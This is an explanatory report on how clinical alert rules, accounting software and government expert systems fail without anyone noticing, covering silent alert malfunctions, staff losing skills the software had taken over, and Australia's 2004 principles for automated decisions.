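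The FDA has no complete list of the decision-support programs that hospitals use, because their makers do not have to register them, and it has no steady supply of error reports about them. The Cures Act lets the agency bring a type of exempt software back under regulation if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely. Nobody is obliged to send the agency the evidence it would need for that finding, so this power is probably weaker in practice than on paper. Hospitals hold most of the evidence, and a hospital can fail to notice that a rule has stopped working.

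The 2026 change widens this gap. Between 2022 and 2026, a company that wanted to sell a cardiovascular risk score had to bring it to the FDA, and the agency's staff learned something from each application about how such programs fail. Now the simpler scores go straight to clinics, and reviewers see mainly the urgent or unusual ones. Gonzalez and Newberger, who thought the agency had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, still worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. The FDA can reverse its decision at any time, but it would then have less experience with these products than it would otherwise have had.

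Given its limited budget, the FDA could defensibly leave most advice software to doctors. The lack of a register of that software, or of any duty to report serious errors, is much harder to defend, because both would have cost a small fraction of what full review costs, and Sotos had described most of how they would work in a 1995 email.

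## Hospital alert rules that failed without anyone noticing

An alert rule checks a patient's electronic record and shows the doctor a message when certain conditions hold. The FDA generally leaves oversight of these rules to the hospitals that use them.

These rules have the same if-then form as MYCIN's. *Design of a Clinical Event Monitor* (Hripcsak, Clayton and colleagues, 1996) divides each rule into an event that triggers it, a condition it tests, and an action, often a message. For example, a doctor orders a drug (the event), the patient already takes another drug that reacts badly with it (the condition), and a warning appears (the action).

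MYCIN advised only doctors who consulted it and typed in the facts. An alert rule uses facts already in the patient's record and shows its alert without a request from the doctor, which is probably a large part of why hospitals adopted alerts and never adopted MYCIN. But a doctor who consulted MYCIN and got no reply would have known it was broken, whereas a broken alert rule shows nothing, just as a working one does when no alert is needed.

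Some hospitals once wrote all their own alerts, and the staff who edited them were still called knowledge engineers. Most hospitals now buy their record systems, and many alerts come with the system or from other suppliers. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) describes who handles a new alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. A senior clinician reviews the request, a committee for an area such as nursing or medication safety decides on it, and an information systems team builds and maintains the rule. The codes that identify drugs and laboratory tests often belong to the pharmacy and the laboratory, so the people who maintain a rule may not control the codes it depends on.

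### The amiodarone alert

This division of work caused a long failure at the same hospital, which Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, reconstructed along with three others. The Brigham then had a record system of its own, with 201 active alerts. One of them concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that commonly makes the thyroid gland underactive. In plain words, the rule was:

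- If the patient has been taking drug 40 for at least a year,
- and has had no thyroid test in the past year,
- then suggest a thyroid test.

In November 2009, the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking the drug kept code 40 in their records, so their doctors still got the alert. Patients who started it later had code 7099 in theirs, which the rule did not include, so their doctors got no alert.

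This made no difference for the first year, because the rule would not yet have applied to new patients. After that, alerts fell gradually as some of the old patients stopped taking amiodarone and the new patients who started it did not trigger the alert. Doctors still saw the alert every day, but for fewer and fewer of the patients who should have triggered it.

Adam Wright, the study's lead researcher, found the fault by chance in February 2013 while demonstrating the record system for a comparison of several vendors' products. He picked the amiodarone alert as his example and opened the records of test patients who had taken the drug for over a year without a thyroid test, but no alert appeared. Staff traced the problem to the code and corrected the rule the next day, after it had been wrong for 39 months.

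To estimate how many alerts were missing, the researchers fitted a trend line to the periods when the alert worked, allowing for growth over time and for quieter weekends. The line predicted 33,293 alerts during the failure, but 23,519 appeared, a shortfall of 9,774, or 29%. If the expected alerts were spread evenly and none went missing in the first year, about 42% were missing over the remaining 27 months. The number of patients affected was smaller than the number of missing alerts, since the same alert can appear many times for one patient. The researchers counted alerts, not thyroid tests, so the figures can't be used to tell whether anyone was harmed.

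No test before release could have found this fault, because the rule was correct until November 2009. The logical checks in the nuclear guidelines would not have found it afterwards either, because the rule itself had not changed.

### Three more failures

After this discovery, the team plotted how often each of the 201 alerts had appeared over five years. One graph immediately looked wrong because it showed that an alert reminding doctors to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires, had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. The similar alerts for children aged one, three and four had continued normally.

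Someone had added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident, one about the child's sex and the other about whether the child smoked. Neither specified which answers counted, and the system treated a condition without answers as false, so the rule could never be satisfied. The researchers suspect that a knowledge engineer meant to edit a different rule. Someone removed the conditions more than two years later without recording the change.

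In the third failure, an upgrade to the record system included a minor cleanup of the code that processed reminders. The cleanup was not supposed to affect the reminders, but they appeared for the wrong patients, often several times over. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and a cholesterol test.

In the fourth case, an alert suggested aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. The rule relied on a separate service that sorted drugs into classes. After somebody restarted the server, the service began reporting that no drug belonged to aspirin's class, so the alert appeared for every patient with the disease.

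| Alert | Expected number | Actual number | How long it lasted | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for amiodarone | 33,293 | 23,519 | 39 months | A researcher, by chance |
| Lead test at age two | about 176,700 more than appeared | Stopped | 850 days | Researchers, from a graph made later |
| All alerts after the upgrade | 380,835 | 1,240,017 | A few days | Many users, at once |
| Aspirin or similar for heart disease | 24,751 | 94,343 | 19 days | Users, almost at once |

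### Why nobody missed the missing alerts

A doctor interrupted by a false alert can see that it is wrong and has a reason to complain. To notice a missing alert, a doctor usually has to remember the test it should have suggested. The doctors who could notice that the thyroid test alerts had failed were therefore the ones who needed them least.

Doctors also see so many alerts that one fewer is a relief. *Why do users override alerts?* reports that clinicians do not accept about 90% of them. Another hospital used an outside service to check whether scans were appropriate. A faulty connection cut the service's alerts from over 1,000 a day to none for four days, and nobody complained.

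To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one alert malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six from reviewing reports on how their alerts performed. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

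The replies came through a professional mailing list, and people with a failure to report may have been more likely to answer. But the officers could only count malfunctions that somebody had found, and they relied mostly on users, who rarely report an alert that fails to appear. The true frequency could be higher or lower than the survey suggests, though the Brigham was probably not unusual.

### What counting alerts can catch

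A program that counts alerts can detect when one stops appearing, even if users do not notice. Suppose an alert appears about 100 times a week. Every Monday, the program compares last week's count with the average of the eight weeks before. Chance alone gives the count a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the average, or 10 in this case. The program warns staff when the count is more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means below 70 or above 130.

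In week 9, somebody disables the first alert by mistake. The count drops to 0, and the program gives a warning the following Monday.

The second alert has the same fault as the amiodarone rule. From week 9, it appears one fewer time each week as patients with the new code replace those with the old one.

| Week | Alerts that week | Average of previous eight weeks | Program warns below | Warning |
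|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 100 | 70 | No |
| 20 | 88 | 92.5 | 64 | No |
| 40 | 68 | 72.5 | 47 | No |
| 80 | 28 | 32.5 | 15 | No |
| 108 | 0 | 4.5 | No lower limit | No |

The alert disappears over 100 weeks without a warning, because the average falls along with the count. If the program had kept comparing the count with the original average of 100, it would have given a warning in week 39. But a fixed average goes out of date whenever the hospital gains patients or the flu season ends, and then it produces false warnings.

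Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, tried charts of this kind on five years of data from Oregon Health and Science University. Their charts also tested for slower changes, such as eight counts in a row on the same side of the average. An expert examined the graphs of 226 alerts by eye and picked out 21 that looked odd. The charts could handle 154 of the alerts, including 19 of the odd ones. They flagged 18 of those 19, along with 44 that the expert had judged normal.

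That is a lot of extra work for the staff, and the expert's judgment was an imperfect standard. Of the 21 alerts that looked odd, four proved to be malfunctioning, eight had innocent explanations, and nine remained unexplained, partly because the record system overwrote the old version of a rule whenever somebody edited it. Neither analysts nor users had noticed any of the four malfunctions. One was in a flu vaccination reminder that staff had to switch on every autumn. It stayed off for two seasons because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave both times.

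Based on these results, a hospital with 200 alerts should expect one or two malfunctions a year, or nearly four if all nine unexplained cases were also malfunctions.

More elaborate methods may do better. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison in which all six statistical methods tested found known malfunctions in four decision-support systems. But finding a known fault is easier than picking one out of hundreds of healthy alerts.

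Counting the prescriptions a rule checks could catch a slow decline in alerts much earlier. At one medical center, an analyst saw a sudden dip in prescriptions for one brand of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. Doctors had switched to a newly listed brand that the drug's monitoring rule did not include. New prescriptions for amiodarone under code 40 presumably stopped just as abruptly in November 2009, a year before the number of alerts began to fall.

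*Monitoring the Monitor* (1993) describes an automated tracker that Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center already had for its alert rules. When Wright and colleagues searched for earlier reports of malfunctions like theirs, they found only two, both over 20 years old.

### Where the faults come from

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) classified 68 malfunctions from 14 American health care organizations. The cases came from interviews, surveys, alert counts and the comments doctors typed when dismissing alerts.

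| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Staff built the rule wrongly from a sound design | 14 |
| The design itself was wrong | 11 |
| A new code or term appeared and nobody updated the rule | 10 |
| The record software had a defect | 10 |
| Something went wrong in moving rules between test and live systems | 7 |
| The values in the record changed, such as pounds to kilograms | 6 |
| An outside service failed | 4 |
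| Other causes | 6 |

Better testing before release might have caught most of the 25 cases of the first two kinds. In about 30 others, the rule was sound, but a code, a value, an outside service, or the record software had changed or failed. Defects in the record software almost always appeared during upgrades. Testing a rule once, however thoroughly, can't prevent faults of this sort.

Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions. In 33 cases an alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 an alert failed to appear. The count of 18 is probably too low, because users rarely report a missing alert.

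A new product can also break an existing alert rule. Until 2021, varenicline was a tablet that helped people stop smoking. That year the FDA also approved it as a nasal spray for dry eyes. One organization had an alert for smokers who were not taking any medicine to help them quit. The rule identified those medicines by ingredient, so the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, report that one of them discovered this after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray. They recommend searching for lists that mix tablets with eye drops or creams, and automatically notifying knowledge engineers whenever an existing drug appears in a new form.

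### Programmes to repair alerts

Most recent programmes address the opposite problem, alerts that appear too often. The best documented is Clickbusters at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, which McCoy, Russo and colleagues described in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (2022). Vanderbilt had 419 alerts, which appeared about 488,000 times a week. Clinicians chose alerts to review, looked at how users responded, checked the medical evidence, and proposed changes. The three who scored the most points won a trophy.

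In two rounds of about three months, 24 people reviewed 84 alerts. They changed 42, switched off 10, and left 32 as they were. Weekly alerts fell by about 71,000, or 15%. More than half of that drop came from a single unnecessary alert that a primary care doctor had identified. Some participants spent two hours on the work and others 20 or more. That is little time for a hospital, but Vanderbilt could draw on 70 clinicians trained to build such rules.

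Clickbusters also produced an inventory that named the builder and the medical expert for each alert, which helps with tracing any kind of fault. But the scoring steered people away from silent faults, because alerts that appeared often and that doctors often dismissed earned the most points. An alert that had stopped working would have been near the bottom of the list.

The Mayo Clinic's programme had the same blind spot. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened about 1,500 alerts from the first half of 2023, but looked only at the times staff dismissed them. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of these dismissals. Dismissals of one alert rose sharply in April, when the clinic ended universal masking for COVID-19. It warned bedside nurses about patients without the right isolation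 precautions, although its designers had meant it for infection control staff. The clinic's panel of more than 30 experts did not know the alert, so the researchers had to convene two more groups to explain it. The researchers recommended limiting it to infection control staff and found that nobody was clearly responsible for an alert once it was in use.

Neither programme measured whether patients did better. Removing useless alerts may still make silent failures easier to notice, since a doctor who gets five useful alerts a day is more likely to notice when one stops appearing than a doctor who dismisses fifty. No published study appears to have tested whether it does.

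### Which abilities the Brigham lacked

The Brigham had its own source code, knowledge engineers and researchers who specialized in these rules. It changed the rule within a day of finding the amiodarone fault. Its doctors could order a thyroid or lead test without a reminder, although the study does not show how often they did.

The hospital was much weaker at the other three abilities. It had a list of its alerts but apparently no reliable way to find which rules used drug code 40, so nothing prompted whoever changed the code to warn the rule's maintainers. Nobody routinely checked whether the alerts were still appearing. Tracing a fault was also difficult. Knowledge engineers were supposed to record every edit in a separate database, but it listed no changes to the lead rule since 2006. A little-known automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to see earlier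 versions of the rule.

A research team with a federal grant graphed all 201 alerts, which made it possible to check them again, and used the tapes and source code to trace faults. Hospitals with commercial systems seldom have the source code, so they would probably need the vendor's help to trace a fault as far.

The Brigham has since moved to a commercial record system, and by 2022 Adam Wright was at Vanderbilt, where he helped lead Clickbusters. Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at the Brigham between September 2023 and March 2024. Staff there now test new alerts silently for several weeks before doctors see them, which is a real improvement. Upkeep is weaker. The information systems team meets monthly to review alerts that doctors almost never accept, and retires at most two a month out of thousands. The only member of that team they interviewed said, "We've probably slacked a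 bit in the maintenance."

Committee members also said that the hospital's safety leaders worry more about a missing alert than an unnecessary one. But the monthly review selects alerts that doctors rarely accept. The amiodarone alert kept appearing for patients with the old code, so a fault like that would not bring an alert up for review.

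## An accounting firm that lost the skill its software had taken over

In 2015 a group of accountants at a Finnish company lost a program that had done one of their tasks for seven years, and found they could no longer do it themselves. The Brigham's doctors, by contrast, could still order the thyroid test when their reminder failed. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs how the accountants lost the skill.

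The researchers came across the loss of skill while studying automation in general. In November 2016 they interviewed 13 accountants and managers at the company, and three experienced accountants said they were struggling with work that the program used to do. The researchers went back with narrower questions, and also spoke to the program's vendor and the national association of accounting firms. By 2020 they had held 25 interviews with 16 people. They guaranteed anonymity, so the names of the company (AccComp), the program (FAMSyst) and the staff are invented.

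An earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), described AccComp as an IT service firm that had used the program for over a decade. The 2023 paper described it as an accounting firm that had used the program for seven years. The company is clearly the same, since both papers give it almost 1,000 staff, the same specialities and a switch of systems in 2015. Both labels fit, because AccComp develops business software and does other companies' accounts. Seven years is probably the better figure, since the later paper draws on more interviews, including several with the team leader who managed the program's introduction in 2008.

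### What the software did

Companies write off part of the cost of a machine or building each year, which accountants call depreciation. In Finland the amount a company writes off in its accounts can differ from the amount it deducts for tax, and somebody has to track the difference.

Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts write off €10,000 a year, while the tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. (The figures are invented.)

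| End of year | Value in the accounts | Value for tax | Gap to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €90,000 | €75,000 | €15,000 |
| 2 | €80,000 | €56,250 | €23,750 |
| 3 | €70,000 | €42,188 | €27,812 |

If nobody records the gap, the balance sheet is wrong, and after a few years and a few hundred machines the error is very hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn this work mostly by doing it.

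Accountants using FAMSyst entered each asset's price and depreciation method. The program calculated both sets of figures, recorded the difference between them, and produced a report laid out exactly like the tax office's form. It also drafted answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The vendor updated the program whenever the law changed. Pressing F1 displayed the steps behind a figure, much as MYCIN's HOW command did.

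AccComp's managers knew they needed somebody who understood the subject. They appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended outside courses and passed the lessons on. They encouraged the others to attend too, but didn't require it, and nobody tested what they knew.

### The switch in 2015

AccComp's senior managers wanted one standard platform for all accounting, so in 2015 they replaced FAMSyst and the main accounting system with a single product that had no special functions for fixed assets. They did not realize how much the accountants depended on FAMSyst. The accountants asked to keep some features, but not the most important one, because they didn't know FAMSyst had been performing it. One of them recalled that the project left out some "luxury feature", which was the function that recorded the gap. The key user disliked the decision and left the company soon afterwards.

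The accountants now had to manage depreciation in Excel, and none of them recorded the gaps. Some months after the switch, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. According to the 2018 paper, the missing entries eventually covered two years. One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures at all. AccComp had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's vendor, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct reports. When Carol, the head of the unit, asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report.

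Part of this was ordinary bad planning, since any new system that lacks a necessary function will cause trouble, whoever uses it. But an accountant who knew the subject would have noticed a missing entry when closing the first year's books, so the delay is decent evidence that the firm had lost the knowledge.

Recovery took about two years. The accountants could still open old client records in FAMSyst, and they copied its forms into Excel to work out how it had reached its figures. They studied the program's manual and the tax law, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote their own instructions. AccComp ran workshops on example cases and sent staff on Chamber of Commerce courses, this time with compulsory attendance. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. The firm then began automating the repetitive parts of the work again, but expected the members of each team to share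 the knowledge instead of relying on one person.

One of the accountants had not handled fixed assets before FAMSyst, so she had never acquired the skill that her experienced colleagues lost. The longer a firm uses a program, the more of its staff will be in her position.

### How reliance feeds itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a causal model in which effects feed back into their own causes. It starts from the fact that the task is slow and complicated. One remedy is to do the work attentively until practice makes it easier, which takes years. The other is to hand it to a program, which brings relief immediately. The second remedy undermines the first in five steps:

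1. The accountants rely on the program, and the task stops being a burden.
2. The program is always right, so they stop worrying about whether it is. The researchers call this complacency.
3. They pay less attention to the steps of the task, to changes in the rules, and to the results.
4. Their skill fades, or never develops.
5. Doing the task by hand would now be even harder than before, so they have more reason to rely on the program.

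The third step covers different kinds of work, and FAMSyst had an answer for each:

| Part of the job | What FAMSyst did | What the accountants did |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the task | Calculated both depreciations and recorded the gap | Rarely used the F1 explanations |
| Upkeep of competence | Received updates when the law changed | Attended some training, but one recalled tuning out |
| Checking of results | Produced a finished report and draft answers | Sent the report unchecked and pasted in the answers |

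A second feedback loop involves managers. Relying on the software frees up time and the firm's performance improves, so managers see no reason to insist on training. The accountants then pay even less attention. The researchers note that outside pressure can counteract this, for example in hospitals, where society expects staff to stay competent.

The F1 explanations let accountants follow the program's reasoning, but knowing that an explanation was one key away also made it easier not to read it. One accountant said that "you could trust the software to do things right" even without always understanding everything. An explanation facility like MYCIN's is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems if users have no reason to open it.

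The model is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers adapted an existing pattern from the management literature to fit the interviews, and only four interviewees had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody had measured the accountants' skill before 2008 or while the program was running, and people may remember the years before an embarrassing episode as more careless than they were. Professional accountants who reviewed the model found it useful, which is mild support. The model also doesn't show how fast skill fades. The main finding doesn't depend on the model, though, because AccComp had to pay its old vendor to correct reports that its own accountants should have been able to produce.

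### Why nobody noticed

The usual indicators of the unit's performance all improved after the firm adopted FAMSyst. Errors in reports became rare, the tax office asked fewer questions, and the accountants had time for other work. A manager looking at these indicators would have concluded, correctly, that the unit was doing better.

The accountants had no warning either. People find out they have forgotten a skill when they try to use it, and for seven years none of the accountants had to. The firm also still seemed to have the knowledge, since the software gave correct answers every day and the key user could handle anything unusual. Amy, one of the accountants, said she had "no worries whatsoever" at the time.

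Counting alerts could catch some of those missing at the Brigham, but a similar count would not have helped at AccComp, where the program's output was fine and the staff had lost the skill. To discover this, a manager would have had to give an accountant a client's papers, switch off the program, and compare the accountant's answer with the program's.

### The theory of technology dominance

Auditors had worried about this much earlier. In the 1980s the large accounting firms built expert systems for their own staff, such as Coopers & Lybrand's ExperTAX, which helped with clients' tax planning. Leading firms later abandoned such efforts, although the systems could have cut labour costs. In 1998 the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance, which Seethamraju and Hecimovic's *AI Use in Auditing* describes as an attempt to explain why.

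The theory predicts that people rely less on a system's advice when they have experience with the task, and more when the task is complex, when they know the system well, and when it approaches the problem the way they do. If this is right, experienced auditors had little use for the expert systems, and the juniors who relied on them were the least able to spot a bad answer, as with the resident and the student in MYCIN's test.

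Arnold and Sutton also predicted that, in the long run, people who rely on a system will lose skill and knowledge in the whole field will grow more slowly. The second prediction is more worrying, because a rule base contains what specialists knew when it was written, and if auditors stop working problems out for themselves, fewer of them will discover anything worth adding.

Tests of the theory support its account of reliance fairly well. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite two studies that found support for most of its propositions. In research on tax work, inexperienced users made worse decisions when a system prompted them, while experienced users coped with the prompts. Another study found that novices who searched a company's controls for weaknesses on their own found more than novices who relied on a system. Junior auditors whose software closely prescribed their steps also felt they were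 better auditors, because the work had become easier.

The evidence on long-term loss of skill is more mixed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues list studies in which long-term users of audit software knew fewer facts and less about how to do the work. But they also cite a study of company-wide business software that found no loss, and another in which people knew less about their task but made up for it by knowing more about the system. AccComp's accountants had probably made up for their loss in the same way. That worked until 2015, when knowing how to run FAMSyst suddenly stopped being useful.

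Firms now say they are careful about this. Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, mostly partners and managers at large audit firms, who said that AI tools were narrow in scope and generally optional, and that they left the judgment to auditors. The interviews are useful evidence of what the firms intend, but nobody tested the auditors' skills. Automatic explanations may be a more concrete safeguard. Arnold and colleagues found in 2023 that novices lose less skill when a system gives explanations automatically, whereas FAMSyst gave them only when somebody pressed a key.

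### Detecting polyps with the AI switched off

Medical researchers have measured performance before and after a system arrived, which was not possible at AccComp. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of that doctor's performance.

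In late 2021, four Polish centres installed a narrow AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The centres were in a trial, so the system was on some days and off others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked back at examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before installation and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

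| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the markings become less focused when they have to search without them.

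The last row of the table makes that explanation harder to accept. If the doctors had only grown used to help, their adenoma detection rate should have returned to at least 28.4% with the AI on, but it was 25.3%. The difference could be chance, or something could have been lowering detection on all days.

A heavier workload is an obvious possible explanation for the fall in detection. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that tiredness or lack of time could explain the fall. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill, rather than change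 their habits, in three months. The researchers had no data on how long each examination took, which would have helped to settle the question. They also acknowledge that the biggest falls were at the centres with the highest starting rates, which may just have had a good few months beforehand.

The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed at about 0.06. Budzyń and colleagues have since said that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the next step is a rigorous trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Budzyń study.

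A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
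|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. A loss of attention might appear only while doctors are switching and wear off later.

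The two results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so a decline nearly as large as the Polish one is possible. These doctors also did no better with the AI than without it, and may never have relied on it. If so, the model from AccComp would predict no loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors benefited from the AI, but they were also gaining experience, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

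Two other studies give some reassurance. A Japanese study found that detection without AI did not decline over three years. However, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study by Oxford researchers, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often with the AI off. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths, which would be a problem of attention while using it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that learning with AI improved trainees' later examinations, though it studied only six doctors.

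On balance, the Polish study is a reason to run a proper trial, but only weak evidence that AI makes doctors worse. It is much stronger evidence that hospitals should keep measuring performance without AI, since nobody would have noticed the fall if the centres had left the system on every day.

### When losing a skill is harmless

People often lose skills to technology, usually without harm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite typing replacing handwriting and automatic gearboxes replacing manual ones. Keeping up a useless skill takes time away from learning a useful one. AccComp's accounting manager pointed out that profit margins in outsourced accounting are thin, and that doing fixed assets by hand could use up most of them. By all accounts, FAMSyst was also extremely reliable. If AccComp had kept it, the lost skill might never have harmed a client.

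Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about colonoscopy in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They write that clinicians who leave part of a task to a reliable tool practise that part less and pay more attention to other things, such as examining the whole bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong.

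The argument fails when people remain accountable for the result. A driver with an automatic gearbox does not have to answer for how it changes gear. AccComp's accountants were legally responsible for their clients' records, and misreporting in Finland can mean extra tax for the company or, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant. Yet they were submitting reports they could not have checked. By signing, they assured the client and the tax office that a competent person vouched for the figures, which was no longer true. Any law that requires a human to oversee a system also assumes that the human is competent to do so.

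A firm can rely on its vendor for the skill it has lost, as AccComp did when the vendor's consultants rescued it. Buying expertise is sensible for many tasks, but a vendor is not an independent check on its own program, and it gains bargaining power over customers who can't manage without it. It can also disappear, as the builders of many 1980s expert systems did.

Accountants can keep enough skill to check the software's results without spending much time on it. Suppose AccComp had five accountants working on fixed assets, and each spent two days a year doing one client's figures by hand and comparing them with FAMSyst's. That would take ten working days in total, or about 4% of one person's year. Managers would have learned who could still do the work, and they might well have found the entry that nobody knew FAMSyst was making.

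For doctors, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. The practice is easy to arrange, but detecting a decline from the records takes many examinations. A hospital needs about 820 examinations without AI in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the three months before the AI arrived, so at that rate one of them would need almost five years to reach 820. A large department could detect a decline in its doctors as a group, but it would struggle to identify which ones had got worse.

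## Australia's rules for expert systems in government, and Robodebt

Unlike AccComp with FAMSyst, the Australian government had rules about how much of its expert systems' work its staff should still be able to check. The Administrative Review Council, an independent body that advised on how officials make decisions and how people can challenge them, published 27 principles in 2004. In 2015 the government closed the Council and started Robodebt, which went on to demand money from about half a million welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing.

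### The 2004 principles

The Council began by surveying the expert systems that federal agencies were using or planning. John McMillan, a Council member and then the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, describes them in *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making* (2007). Some calculated a person's tax, family benefits or veterans' pension. Others decided whether officers should inspect an imported cargo, ranked military officers for promotion, or prompted officials to consider penalizing a nursing home. The heaviest users included the tax office and Centrelink, the welfare agency, according to CIO Australia's *Government review finds humans better experts than software*. Centrelink reviewed people's entitlements 4.4 million times in the 2003 financial year.

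The Council had good reasons to accept automation. Australian law on benefits is complicated and parliament amends it often, while the staff who apply it change jobs and get limited training. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) recounts the Council's conclusion that mistakes were likely in these conditions. A program at least applies the same rules to everyone, and the current ones if somebody keeps it up to date. The Department of Veterans' Affairs had a system with more than 9,700 rules, about 50% more than XCON had in 1987. The department estimated that 30% fewer officers were deciding 30% more claims, which is about 86% more per officer.

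The Council wrote its principles to protect five values of administrative law in automated decisions: lawfulness, fairness, rationality, openness and efficiency. It also wanted people to keep ultimate control of decisions and responsibility for them. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making*, the Council's view was that a program may help an official with any decision, but should generally decide alone only where the law leaves nothing to judgment. In Ana's case, a program could decide whether 20 hours a week is under 35, but an official would have to decide whether she "regularly" cares for her mother.

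The National Welfare Rights Network, which represented benefit claimants, thought this did not go far enough. It argued that no set of rules could cover every situation in people's lives, so rule-based programs had no place in these decisions. McMillan disagreed and wanted to favour accountability over discretion. The Council's compromise seems sensible, but it depends on somebody noticing which parts of a decision need judgment.

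In 2007 the principles became a practical guide. Sixteen agencies worked on it and consulted eight more, and it included a checklist of 120 questions for system designers. Under the guide, an agency should be able to identify the statute or policy manual behind each rule. A named "policy owner" should confirm that the rules matched the law, and check again whenever the law or the courts' reading of it changed. Staff should be able to check decisions by hand. The system should keep an audit trail in plain English, showing each step towards a decision and which officers had opened the record. Even where the law allowed a program to decide alone, an identifiable officer should bear the final responsibility.

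An agency that followed this advice would probably have caught the mistaken "household" in Ana's Rule 4, because the policy owner would have compared the rule with the statute. McMillan also described the failures his office already saw in complaints. Systems recalculated people's debts when new data arrived, and officers tended to believe whatever the screen showed. In the worst cases, an agency wrongly decided that somebody owed it money.

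But the guide was only advice, and an agency that ignored it faced no penalty.

### Closing the Council

In 2014 a government review of public spending recommended merging the Council into the Attorney-General's Department. The government agreed the next year, as part of an effort to reduce the number of public bodies. Coombs, writing for the parliamentary library, reports that this and other cuts in the Attorney-General's area would save $54.2 million over five years. (All amounts in this section are in Australian dollars.) The Council stopped meeting in 2015. The Attorney-General's Department took over its functions, according to the department's *About the ARC*.

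A department can write guidance as well as a council can, but it serves the ministers whose programs it might need to criticize. By contrast, the Attorney-General called the Council a "watchdog for the citizen" at its first meeting in 1977.

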